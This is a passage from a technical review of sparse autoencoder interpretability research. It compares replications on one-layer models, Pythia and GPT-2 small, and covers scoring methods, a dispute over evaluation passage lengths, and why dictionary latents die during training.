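A later reproduction stayed closer to Anthropic's model and training recipe. Shehper's code repository *sparse-dictionary-learning* (2024) documents a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons, the same sizes as Anthropic's. Shehper trained it from scratch on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in about three days on one graphics card. The settings in the code imply about 98 billion training tokens, close to Anthropic's 100 billion, but OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so the model went through the same text about 11 times.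 Its final loss was 4.609, equivalent to choosing among about 100 equally likely next tokens.

Shehper then trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on 4 billion activation vectors, half as many as Anthropic used. The resampling followed Anthropic's procedure and took place at the same four points in training. The code resets the decoder lengths every 1,000 steps, which avoids Nanda's bug.

| | Bricken and colleagues, run A/1 | Nanda | Shehper |
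|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 512, ReLU | 2,048, GELU | 512, GELU |
| Model's training text | The Pile | Web text and Python code | OpenWebText |
| Latents | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Activation vectors | 8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
| Resampling | Towards badly reconstructed inputs | Random weights | Towards badly reconstructed inputs |
| Latents neither dead nor ultra-low-density | 89% | About 40% | About 88% |
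| Loss recovered | 79% | 92% | Not stated |
| Interpretability check | 162 latents and neurons, rated blind | 8 latents | Selected examples |

Shehper reports that 93% of the latents were alive and that 5% of those had ultra-low density. That leaves about 88% of the dictionary in the main group, almost exactly Anthropic's share. The match may be partly luck, because Shehper probably did not use Anthropic's cutoff of one token in a million. Shehper gives no cutoff for the 5%, but the program that displays the latents labels them ultra-low density if they fire on fewer than 60 of the tokens it samples. The difference from Nanda's 40% is still large and suggests that Anthropic's resampling procedure helps, although Shehper also had about eight times as much data for each latent as Nanda did.

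Many of the latents that Shehper lists resemble Anthropic's. One is for Hebrew, which was also among Anthropic's case studies, and others are for French, German, Japanese, programming code and LaTeX. Narrower ones include one for sports leagues like the NHL and NBA, one for Donald Trump and one for the letters "at" inside words like "Croatian". Shehper picked these by hand from 4,096 latents, so they show that such latents exist but not how common they are. Shehper also published a browser for the dictionary, so anyone could draw latents at random and rate them.

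The reproduction covers less of Anthropic's evidence about how latents affect the model's output. The browser lists the tokens that each latent makes more or less likely, but it does not show the effect of removing a latent, which Shehper lists as still to be added. The reproduction also has no automated interpretability score. The training code calculates the loss recovered, but the write-up does not include it.

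The repository's instructions also describe a run on 800 million activation vectors in which the best L1 coefficient was about 0.0000003. Shehper remarked that this was far below Anthropic's values and did not know why. The coefficient chosen for the run on 4 billion vectors was 0.001, more than 3,000 times larger. This difference is unexplained, but earlier code may have summed the penalty over each batch of 8,192 vectors, whereas the published code averages it. Multiplying the small coefficient by 8,192 gives about 0.0025, close to both the later value and Nanda's 0.003.

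## Did the method find interpretable features in Pythia models?

Sparse autoencoders also found interpretable latents in Pythia, a family of public language models from the research group EleutherAI. The evidence is strongest for the early layers of the residual stream in a six-layer model, and weaker for the later layers and for MLP activations, the part of a model that Anthropic had studied.

Pythia-70M has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 neurons in each MLP. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. Both are harder tests than a one-layer model, where a researcher can read a latent's effect from the weights. In a deeper model, later layers can transform or cancel what a latent contributes, so the researcher has to remove the latent, run the rest of the model and see what changes. Later layers also process the output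 of earlier layers, so their features may be more complicated.

### A tentative count of 600

In *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM* (July 2023), Logan Riggs Smith claimed that a dictionary had learned more than 600 features in one MLP layer of Pythia-70M. He trained two dictionaries separately on the neurons of layer 2 and computed the maximum cosine similarity (MCS) between their latents. Like Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, he took a close match as a sign that a latent was real. He then spent about two minutes on each of the 70 latents with the highest MCS.

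The figure of 600 therefore assumes that a judgement about the best-matched latents also holds for several hundred others. It is also less than a third of the number of neurons, so it does not show that the layer has more features than neurons. Riggs Smith expected 8,000 to 16,000 features to be learnable, or four to eight per neuron, but gave no argument for that range. Most low-MCS latents were dead, and those he could check tended to look more polysemantic. After training other dictionaries on more data, he found more unmatched latents that seemed meaningful, so counting matches probably misses some meaningful latents.

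He studied one latent in detail. It fires on a dollar sign that opens a LaTeX formula but not on one that closes it. He also read weaker examples, in case the strongest ones were misleading, and found a faint response to the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff". He then put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the phrase "for all $". The tokens that lowered the latent's activation most were related to money, which fits the LaTeX interpretation. The latent's effect on the model's output was less clear. Removing it seemed to affect only LaTeX-related tokens, but it made some more likely and others less likely.

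Effects were easier to understand in the residual stream, where Riggs Smith soon reported more than 3,000 features in *Really strong features found in residual stream*. Most responded to a single word or to closely related ones, such as "not" and "'t". One exception fires on text in title case, and removing this feature lowered the log-probability of "Of" by 4, making the word about 55 times less likely. Another fires on last names, and its activation fell when he deleted the first name from the text. The deletion left the current token unchanged, so the feature must respond to more than that token. He had not yet compared any of these features with a baseline.

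### How the Pythia paper scored latents

Cunningham and colleagues made that comparison in their paper, which later appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2024. Their residual stream autoencoders had between half and eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, or 256 to 4,096 for Pythia-70M. The main scores come from dictionaries of 1,024 latents.

Like Anthropic's team, they scored each latent by the correlation between predicted and true activations. They followed a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons:

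1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, recorded the latent's activation on every token, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They selected the 20 fragments with the highest activations and showed five of them to GPT-4, along with the activations. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what makes the latent fire.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5, which predicted the latent's activation on each token of ten other fragments. Five of these were strongly activating fragments, and five came at random from the fragments on which the activation varied at all.

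They skipped any latent whose activation varied on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the scores leave out the rarest latents.

The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary give an idea of typical results. Their numbering is arbitrary, so the researchers did not pick them for their scores.

| Latent | GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
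| 1 | Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| 2 | The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| 3 | The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average of these five scores is about 0.31. Latent 3 scored highest, though its explanation joins things with no obvious connection, so a high score does not prove that a latent has a single meaning. An explanation that correctly lists several unrelated meanings can also predict activations well. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Latent 4 may have other meanings besides legal text, or GPT-4 may have described it badly.

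### Latents against other directions

The researchers scored 150 latents in each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream and compared them with directions from four other sources:

- The individual dimensions of the residual stream, which are its counterpart to neurons.
- Random directions.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.
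- Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as far as possible from a normal distribution.

In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all four alternatives. By layer 4 they did about as well as ICA, the best of the four, and in layer 5 they were barely ahead.

Cunningham already knew of a weakness in this kind of scoring from an earlier test, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*. In that test, latents from layer 2 of the residual stream scored no higher than the stream's individual dimensions. Some dimensions have high values throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers, so an explanation like "numeric values" was enough to tell the strongly activating fragments from the random ones. This produced a high correlation even though the explanation could not predict which tokens within a fragment had the higher values.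 When Cunningham scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the latents scored higher than every alternative on both.

The Pythia paper nevertheless used mixed fragments for its main comparison, because a small random sample would seldom contain a strong activation of a rare latent. When the researchers repeated the scoring on random fragments alone, all the scores fell, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers.

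The researchers also tested whether the latents had an unfair advantage because an autoencoder's bias sets weak activations to zero, whereas a PCA direction is active on everything to one side of zero. They kept only the strongest PCA and ICA directions on each token, as many as the average number of active latents. The difference in sparsity explained only a small part of the gap. ICA was still at a disadvantage because it was slow to run and learned from only about 4 million activation vectors, fewer than the autoencoders used.

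These comparisons are good evidence that latents in the early layers are easier to explain than other directions. They do not show that the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, because dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were similarly interpretable. The larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately. None of the baselines came from an untrained model, so the scores don't measure how much of the interpretability depends on what Pythia learned.

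### Changing the name in a sentence

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's behavior. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model must predict who receives something. After "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the right continuation is "Bob". In a second version of the sentence, "Vanessa" replaces "Bob". The researchers aimed to make Pythia-410M, when given the Bob sentence, predict as if it had been given the Vanessa sentence, while changing as few latents as possible.

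They first ran the model on the Vanessa sentence and saved the activation of every latent at layer 11. Then they ran it on the Bob sentence up to the same layer and edited the residual stream vector x at each token:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

Here fⱼ is the activation of latent j in the Bob sentence, f̄ⱼ is its activation in the Vanessa sentence, and dⱼ is its direction in the dictionary. The sum covers only the latents chosen for the edit, and the rest of the vector stays unchanged. The model's remaining layers then ran on the edited vectors.

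The researchers measured how well an edit worked using the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ. It is zero when the edited model's predictions exactly match those for the Vanessa sentence. A search algorithm ordered the latents so that adding the next one usually brought the predictions closer, on average over 50 examples. The researchers did the same with PCA directions.

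The sparse dictionaries needed fewer latents than PCA needed directions to get equally close to the target, and they changed the residual stream less. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. The researchers measured how close the predictions came to the target, not when the answer switched from Bob to Vanessa, so the results compare curves and don't identify a fixed number of latents that changes the answer.

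PCA did have one advantage, which the team acknowledges in its online summary of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. With enough directions PCA can reach the target exactly, but the autoencoder can't. Suppose the researchers patch every latent. The edited vector is then

x′ = (reconstruction of the Vanessa vector) + (Bob vector − reconstruction of the Bob vector)

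The second part is the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the Bob sentence, which no change to the latents can remove. Sparser dictionaries reconstruct less accurately, so changing their latents leaves a larger gap to the target.

The test is better evidence of an effect than a few chosen examples, because it compares whole dictionaries on a behaviour that played no part in their training. But it covers only one simple task, and the researchers said more work was needed to find out whether the result holds for other tasks.

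### The apostrophe latent

The paper's main case study is latent 556, which fires mostly on apostrophes. Its strongest activations are the most consistently on apostrophes, while weaker ones include other punctuation. By contrast, the single residual stream dimension that best represents apostrophes responds to many other tokens at middling and low values.

To find out what the latent does, the researchers lowered the residual stream along the latent's direction just far enough to switch it off. The logit for "s", which usually follows an apostrophe in a possessive or in "let's", fell most. About 12,000 logits fell at least slightly, but the effect on "s" is the one the interpretation predicts.

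Latent 556 responds to only some apostrophes. Other latents fire on those in "I'll" and "don't", just as Anthropic found more than one latent for Arabic script. This division makes sense for a model that predicts the next token, since a different token follows the apostrophe in each case. The researchers found latent 556 by looking for latents active on an apostrophe in a test sentence, so it is not a typical example.

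In a model with several layers, researchers can also study what makes a latent fire. The team started from a latent in layer 5 that predicts a closing parenthesis. They removed the layer 4 latents one at a time, measured how much the layer 5 latent's activation dropped, and repeated this for earlier layers. This gave a tree of latents, which they interpreted as detecting various reasons to expect a closing parenthesis.

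### Where the method did worse

The parenthesis latent matters because it comes from the last layer, where the automated scores were weakest. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that the scoring may be at fault. Later features may be more complex, and they are often best described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given. The parenthesis latent fits the second explanation, but one latent is not enough evidence to choose between the two.

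The MLP layers gave mixed results. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but a large number were dead, except in the early layers. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, which left fewer usable latents than neurons. Letting the encoder and decoder use separate matrices kept more latents alive, but the researchers still could not reliably train a large working dictionary for the middle and later MLPs. The paper's MLP scores come from dictionaries with one latent per neuron. They support Anthropic's claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but not its claim that a layer contains many more features than neurons.

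The dictionaries also lost information. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, an increase of 0.47 in the loss. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

In the online summary, the team says it did not find all the features. Better training might recover the rest, or some features might not be directions. In the paper, the researchers varied the L1 penalty and found no sharp bend in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction that would mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

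### Marks and Mueller's open dictionaries

In December 2023 Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released a new set of dictionaries for Pythia-70M, which Marks described in *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*. They mostly followed Anthropic's training method, including its resampling of dead latents, and used about 800 million tokens from the Pile. They trained the dictionaries on the MLP's 512-dimensional output instead of its 2,048 neuron values, as Nanda had suggested after his own replication. For each layer they trained one dictionary with 8,192 latents and another with 32,768, and gave the larger one an L1 coefficient three times as high.

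| Layer | L0 (8,192 latents) | Alive | Loss recovered | L0 (32,768 latents) | Alive | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 3 | 17.4% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 45 | 88.7% | 92.4% | 11 | 15.9% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 62 | 58.7% | 86.7% | 16 | 11.8% | 72.4% |
| 3 | 175 | 58.8% | 90.2% | 40 | 22.6% | 76.5% |
| 4 | 174 | 80.6% | 92.7% | 29 | 19.0% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 235 | 67.2% | 97.2% | 44 | 13.0% | 93.1% |

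The larger dictionary for layer 2 has the smallest share of live latents, but it still has nearly 3,900, which is more than seven per dimension of the MLP output and almost two per neuron. Marks and Mueller therefore got large working dictionaries from every MLP layer, which Cunningham and colleagues had not managed. Marks and Mueller changed too many things at once to tell which change mattered most.

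Having many live latents does not make them interpretable. Marks thought the L1 penalty on the larger dictionaries had been too high, because few of their latents were alive and they recovered less of the loss than the smaller dictionaries. Even so, their latents seemed more interpretable to him, though he found it hard to tell. He suspected that the smaller dictionaries reconstructed well in the later layers because they contained many latents that fired very often and had no clear meaning.

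He tested this on the smaller dictionary for layer 3 by deleting the 2,041 latents that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens. This removed more than three quarters of all latent activity, cutting L0 from 175 to just under 40, but reduced the loss recovered only from 90.2% to 77.9%. The pruned dictionary performed about as well as the larger one did at a similar L0.

Marks also described four of the remaining latents in that dictionary, drawn at random from different frequencies. One fires on the line break after the "field of the invention" section of a patent, another on "is" in the phrase "this is", and a third on the last token of long file and variable names. The fourth and most frequent fires on a mixture of LaTeX, web addresses and code. Three of the four latents are clear, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and Marks was the only judge. He did not run the automated scoring that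 Cunningham and colleagues had used, so the two sets of latents can't be compared directly.

Marks and Mueller later released improved dictionaries for the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream of every layer. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks called the MLP and attention dictionaries "pretty good" but the residual stream ones "a mixed bag". Cunningham and colleagues had found the residual stream easier to work with than the MLPs. Since both teams studied versions of the same small model, the difference probably has more to do with how they trained their autoencoders than with where Pythia's interpretable features are.

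## Did it work on GPT-2 small, and could the scores be reproduced?

Sparse autoencoders also found interpretable latents in GPT-2 small, in the residual stream and in the outputs of the attention layers. But when Sam Marks tested Joseph Bloom's residual stream autoencoders, he got far worse scores than Bloom had reported for the same weights, because the two had tested on passages of different lengths.

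### Bloom's twelve autoencoders

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and a 768-dimensional residual stream. For *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom trained one autoencoder on the stream entering each layer. Each has 24,576 latents, or 32 per dimension. The layer 0 autoencoder works only on the embeddings, the vectors for the current token and its position.

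Bloom used 300 million tokens of OpenWebText and an L1 coefficient of 0.00008. He drew training batches from a shuffled buffer of activations, as Nanda had. Training an autoencoder took about three hours. A week earlier, he had needed 20 hours to train one with twice as many latents on a billion tokens.

He credited ghost gradients, a learning rate that starts low and rises, and a better starting value for the decoder bias. The better starting value seemed to prevent dense latents, which fire on more than one token in 100. Dense latents are usually hard to interpret but greatly improve reconstruction, and they had made some of his earlier dictionaries look better than they were.

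The table gives his scores. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction reproduces. The last column is the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations at that layer only, compared with about 3.3 for the intact model.

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Alive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
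| 1 | 14.68 | 98.37% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.80 | 98.07% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.75 | 96.97% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.14 | 95.77% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.61 | 94.90% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.68 | 93.90% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.29 | 93.08% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.47 | 92.57% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 92.05% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.79 | 91.12% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 93.30% | 100% | 3.57 |

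In the training report *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* (2024), Bloom also gives a version of the loss recovered, but warns that it makes the autoencoders look better than they are. As in the earlier GPT-2 XL example, zeroing the residual stream is such a harsh baseline that the raw losses are more informative.

L0 rises through most of the model, which may partly reflect the training objective. Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that activation vectors get longer in later layers. If a vector doubles in length, its squared error quadruples while its L1 penalty only doubles, so a fixed coefficient encourages sparsity less. But another reader quoted a line of Bloom's code that divides the squared error by the length of the vector, measured from the average activation. If that line was in use, both terms would double and the balance would stay the same. The discussion did not settle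 this.

Bloom gave examples as evidence that the latents are interpretable. A latent in layer 2 raises the probability of presidents' first names, one in layer 5 fires on thanks and apologies, and one in layer 10 responds to violence and conflict. He did not estimate what share of the latents are interpretable, but he published displays of all the latents for two layers. Within days, a reader had put more than 3,000 latents from each layer on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, so anyone could draw a random sample and rate it.

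### The bug in the ghost gradients

The correction at the top of Bloom's post concerns ghost gradients. A dead latent's input is always negative, so the ReLU outputs zero even after a small change to the encoder weights, and ordinary training cannot revive the latent. Ghost gradients address this by passing the input through an exponential function, whose output changes even when the input is negative.

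Bloom's code applied the ReLU before the exponential. Every negative input became zero, and the exponential of zero is one. Each dead latent therefore had the value 1 on every text, and its encoder weights still received no useful signal.

After further experiments, Bloom concluded that the later layers had few dead latents mainly because he had cut the dictionaries from about 50,000 latents to about 25,000. He had made that cut after he thought the ghost gradients were working, so he credited them with the effect of both changes. A corrected version of the ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead latents further.

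The scores are still valid despite the bug, because they describe the weights he released, regardless of how he trained them. But the table is not evidence that ghost gradients work. The main text of the post still attributes the low number of dead latents to ghost gradients, so readers who skip the correction may believe the wrong explanation.

### The same weights, but different scores

Marks loaded Bloom's autoencoders for layers 1 and 7 and scored them with his own code. He then repeated the test on OpenWebText, the text Bloom had used.

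| | Bloom | Marks, first test | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: loss | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| Layer 1: variance explained | 98.37% | 92% | 95% |
| Layer 1: L0 | 14.68 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Layer 1: alive | 83.4% | 54% | 46% |
| Layer 7: loss | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |
| Layer 7: variance explained | 93.08% | 82% | 86% |
| Layer 7: L0 | 57.29 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
| Layer 7: alive | 100% | 95% | 96% |

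At layer 1, Bloom's loss is equivalent to choosing among about 28 equally likely next tokens, while Marks's second figure is equivalent to choosing among about 630. Their L0 values nearly agree, so comparing sparsity alone would not have revealed a problem.

Marks attributed the difference in live latents to having counted them on only 8,192 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of never firing in a sample that small. He also noticed that Bloom had calculated the variance without first subtracting the average activation, which makes the variance explained look higher. Bloom agreed that this was a mistake, but correcting it barely changed his scores.

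The loss was harder to explain. Marks thought it equally likely that the error was in his code or in Bloom's, while Bloom put the chance of a simple bug at 80%. They considered several causes:

| Possible cause | Who suggested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom had counted padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a fixed length | Marks | Bloom indicated that he had little padding |
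| Bloom's last test batch was too small to be reliable | Bloom | He tested on more batches and the loss stayed low |
| Marks had used different text | Bloom | The gap remained on OpenWebText |
| Marks had taken activations from the wrong place in the model | Bloom | Marks had compared his activations with those from a second library, and they matched |
| The two programs treated the decoder bias differently | Bloom | He withdrew the idea after finding that Marks's code treated it as his own did |
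| Marks had used longer passages | Logan Riggs Smith | Marks confirmed it |

The decoder bias was a false lead. Bloom tested in the other direction by loading one of Marks's Pythia dictionaries into his own code, and got very poor results. Adding the bias to the activations improved the results, so he thought he had found the cause. But the same change helped only some of Marks's other dictionaries.

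Riggs Smith loaded Bloom's autoencoders and got scores close to Bloom's for the first 128 tokens of a passage, but performance fell sharply after that. Bloom had trained and tested on 128-token passages, while Marks had tested on passages of any length. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

### Why longer passages caused trouble

GPT-2 small accepts passages of up to 1,024 tokens and adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. The training data for Bloom's autoencoders covered only the first 128 positions, leaving out the other 896, or seven-eighths of a full-length passage.

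Marks found no similar decline in his layer 1 dictionary for Pythia-70M, even though he had also trained it on passages of at most 128 tokens. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention layers and add no position vector to the stream, so this result fits the idea that the position vectors caused the problem. The decline was also larger at layer 1 than at layer 7, which fits the same idea because the vectors probably make up a smaller part of the stream once several layers have added to it.

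Marks suggested another possibility, that his training passages had varied in length and Bloom's had not. One commenter thought the likely cause was the combination of position vectors and short training passages, and that changing either would solve the problem. Bloom said he would try training on longer passages, but nobody in the discussion tested this, so the reason for the well-established effect of passage length remains uncertain.

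Both sets of losses were correct. Bloom's measure how well the autoencoders do on passages like those in their training, and Marks's measure how well they do when someone unaware of the limit uses them on ordinary documents. Marks suggested reporting both. The intact model's loss also needs to be measured separately at each length, because language models usually predict better with more context. Subtracting Bloom's baseline of 3.3 from Marks's losses may therefore understate the damage.

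### What two scores must have in common

The weights were identical throughout this dispute, so the scores depended on the evaluation code as well as on the autoencoder. Before comparing two scores, researchers need to check that these details match:

- **Place in the model.** The stream entering layer 1 is different from the stream leaving it.
- **Text and passage length.** A score for each position would reveal a decline that an average over short passages hides.
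- **Tokens counted.** Padding should be left out. The first token also needs a consistent rule, because its activation vector in GPT-2 small is much larger than the others and can dominate an average.
- **Sample size for dead latents.** A small sample makes rare latents look dead.
- **Formulas.** These include whether the variance is measured around the average, and whether the squared error is summed or averaged over the vector's entries. Marks noted that he and Bloom had both averaged it, which for GPT-2 small gives a figure 768 times lower than the usual definition.

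Scoring every autoencoder with the same program removes many of these differences. Bloom and Marks both later contributed to one such program, SAEBench, a suite of eight kinds of measurement (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues also argue that most earlier work relied on indirect measures whose practical relevance was unclear. That criticism applies to reconstruction scores even when everyone calculates them the same way.

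### How much does an extra 0.3 matter?

Even on short passages, some readers thought Bloom had been too generous in calling his reconstruction scores "pretty good". His layer 11 autoencoder raised the loss by about 0.27, as if the model were choosing among about 36 equally likely next tokens instead of 27. One commenter recalled that the loss differs by roughly 0.3 between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which has seven times as many parameters. Bloom had also replaced only one layer at a time, and the errors might add up if he replaced several.

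Another commenter replied that the comparison was inexact because the Pythia figures come from different text and a different tokenizer. Bloom still accepted the general point and proposed changing the claim to say that the scores were good compared with the team's previous results.

The commenters also disagreed about what a higher loss implies. One argued that an autoencoder can help explain a narrow task, or monitor a model, without reproducing the model's behaviour on all text. The critic replied that good reconstruction on a narrow sample is too easy to achieve. In the extreme case of a single token, a researcher could call the whole activation vector one "feature", reconstruct it perfectly and learn nothing about how the model works. The critic therefore considered good reconstruction on all kinds of text a minimum requirement for believing that latents match what the model computes.

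This is a good reason to distrust success on a narrow sample. It applies less to Bloom's low losses in the early layers, because OpenWebText covers many subjects and no single vector could reconstruct it. However, the remaining error might contain something important. One commenter described a small experiment in which an attention head normally attended to "Mary" and not "John". Keeping only the three strongest latents at each position preserved this preference, but when "Martha" replaced "John", the head needed more latents to attend to the correct name. Weak latents, and perhaps details the autoencoder misses altogether, may therefore matter most when the model has to distinguish similar things.

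### Latents in the attention layers

Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda estimated interpretability, which Bloom's study had not done, but they studied attention layers, a different part of the model. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions. The researchers joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector and trained the autoencoder on it. A latent's direction then shows how much each head contributes to that latent.

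*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) first tries this on the second layer of gelu-2l, a two-layer relative of the model in Nanda's replication. It reports a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of about 12 and about 87% of the loss recovered. It examines the first 50 latents, effectively a random sample. About 38 were alive, and the paper rates 82% of those, or about 31, as interpretable. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 92%.

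*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024) reports training autoencoders on all 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small and inspecting the first 30 latents in each layer, including the dead ones. In layer 11, 84% of the latents were dead, so a sample of 30 would contain only about five live ones. The paper's figure of 66% interpretable latents in that layer is therefore very rough.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 live latents at random from each layer and judged 80% interpretable on average. The figure was 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4, but only 60% in layer 8 and 63% in layer 11. Cunningham and colleagues also got weaker results in the later layers of Pythia's residual stream. The loss recovered by Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders ranged from 76% to 99%, and L0 never exceeded 21.

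This sample of 360 latents is much better than Nanda's eight. The researchers also looked at examples from across each latent's activation range, as Anthropic had. But they rated their own latents, and warn that human judgement may be flawed. The percentages also don't show how much easier the latents are to interpret than other directions in the same layer.

The 80% figure applies only to live latents. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 latents in the layer 9 dictionary, and 48% of the layer's latents were dead. If the sample is representative, about 9,800 are live and interpretable, or nearly 13 for each of the vector's 768 dimensions. Some may be narrow variants of one another, but the number is large enough to support Anthropic's claim that a layer can contain many more interpretable directions than dimensions.

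### Checking what the attention latents do

The team studied one latent from the two-layer model in detail. It responds to a form of induction, in which a model continues a pattern it has already seen. If "black" came before "board" earlier in the text, the latent fires when "black" appears again. The team wrote a program to find such cases and compared it with the latent on a million tokens. The correlation was 0.50, lower than the 0.74 for Anthropic's Arabic latent. The latent did not fire on 68 cases that the program flagged, but when the team read them, "board" was clearly not the likely next word.

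Removing the latent increased the model's loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the correct next token. One attention head accounted for 94% of the variance in the latent's activation, and the researchers confirmed that this head performs induction on random repeated text.

A test in GPT-2 small suggests that this latent was not just found by chance. In layer 6, the researchers selected the 158 latents that got at least half their weight from a known induction head. Of these, 117 behaved like induction latents in an automatic test. None of the randomly chosen latents with little weight from that head did.

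The team also found latents that predict the next item in a sequence, repeat a name from earlier in the text, or suppress a word that has already appeared. Several depended mainly on heads that other researchers had linked to the same behaviours using different methods, which makes it less likely that the team was reading meanings into noise. However, the researchers acknowledged that knowing what kinds of latent to expect made those easier to spot. This concern applies less to the latent that completes "two and a" with "half", because they did not expect an attention layer to do that job.

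### MLP layers and OpenAI's autoencoders

There was less evidence for GPT-2 small's MLP layers. A reader of the attention post reported recovering only about 40% of the loss there and asked whether the method worked on MLPs at all. The team replied that its own results were slightly worse for MLPs than for attention but well above 40%, and that the reader had probably trained the autoencoders badly. The team also asked exactly what the 40% measured.

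OpenAI released its own autoencoders for GPT-2 small in June 2024, according to Neuronpedia. They use a method called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token and so does not need the L1 penalty that both Bloom and Kissane's team had used. OpenAI's researchers reported that their method could train very wide dictionaries with few dead latents. Sparse reconstruction therefore does not depend on the L1 penalty, but finding out how many of the live latents are interpretable would still require ratings like those of Kissane and colleagues.

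## Why did so many dictionary entries hardly ever activate?

The one-layer dictionaries differed most in the share of latents that hardly ever fired, which was about 60% in Nanda's and 11% in Anthropic's run A/1. The best explanation so far is that the L1 penalty switches off latents before they represent anything useful, and a ReLU latent rarely recovers once it is off.

### Two counts with different cutoffs

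| Dictionary | Group | Cutoff | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1 | Dead | Never active in 100 million examples | 4% (168 of 4,096) |
| A/1 | Ultra-low density | Active on fewer than one in a million | 7% (292 of 4,096) |
| Nanda | Dead | Never active | None |
| Nanda | Ultra-low density | Active on fewer than one in 10,000 | About 60% |

The two cutoffs for ultra-low density differ by a factor of 100. By the end of Nanda's training, most of his rare latents fired on between one token in 32,000 and one in 10,000, so almost none of them would count as ultra-low-density by Anthropic's cutoff. Nanda's cutoff of one in 10,000 would work just as badly on some of Anthropic's dictionaries. In A/16, for example, the main group of latents centres on a density of about one token in 100,000. His cutoff would discard many of these, although Bricken and colleagues found almost all the latents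 in such groups interpretable.

Both teams saw a histogram of activation densities with two peaks, one for ordinary latents and one for rare ones. A cutoff is useful if it falls between the peaks, and the gap is in a different place in each dictionary. Nanda's cutoff separated his two groups, so his rare group really was much larger than Anthropic's. The peaks can overlap in wide dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, so Bricken and colleagues also used each latent's bias and how well its encoder row matches its dictionary direction to separate the groups. They suspect these two groups partly explain the two peaks Huben had found in cosine similarities between dictionaries.

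### How a latent dies

Let r be the reconstruction error at one token, x − x̂, and take the squared error as a plain sum. When latent i is active, the training loss changes with its activation at the rate

λ − 2 dᵢ·r

where dᵢ is the latent's dictionary direction. If this number is positive, training lowers the activation. That happens whenever the error has a component of less than λ/2 along dᵢ. A latent with a useful direction passes this test on the text it responds to. A latent with a random direction mostly fails it, so nearly every time it fires, training makes it less likely to fire again.

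Once a latent is inactive on every input, the ReLU blocks its gradient. It can then recover only if something else, such as a shift in the bias b, changes its input.

According to Bricken and colleagues, more latents die when the learning rate is too high, the batches are too small, or the data is repetitive, for example because it includes too many tokens from each passage. More latents also die when training runs longer.

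### Two ways of resetting latents

Anthropic's resampling procedure for A/1 had six steps:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, the program found every latent that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
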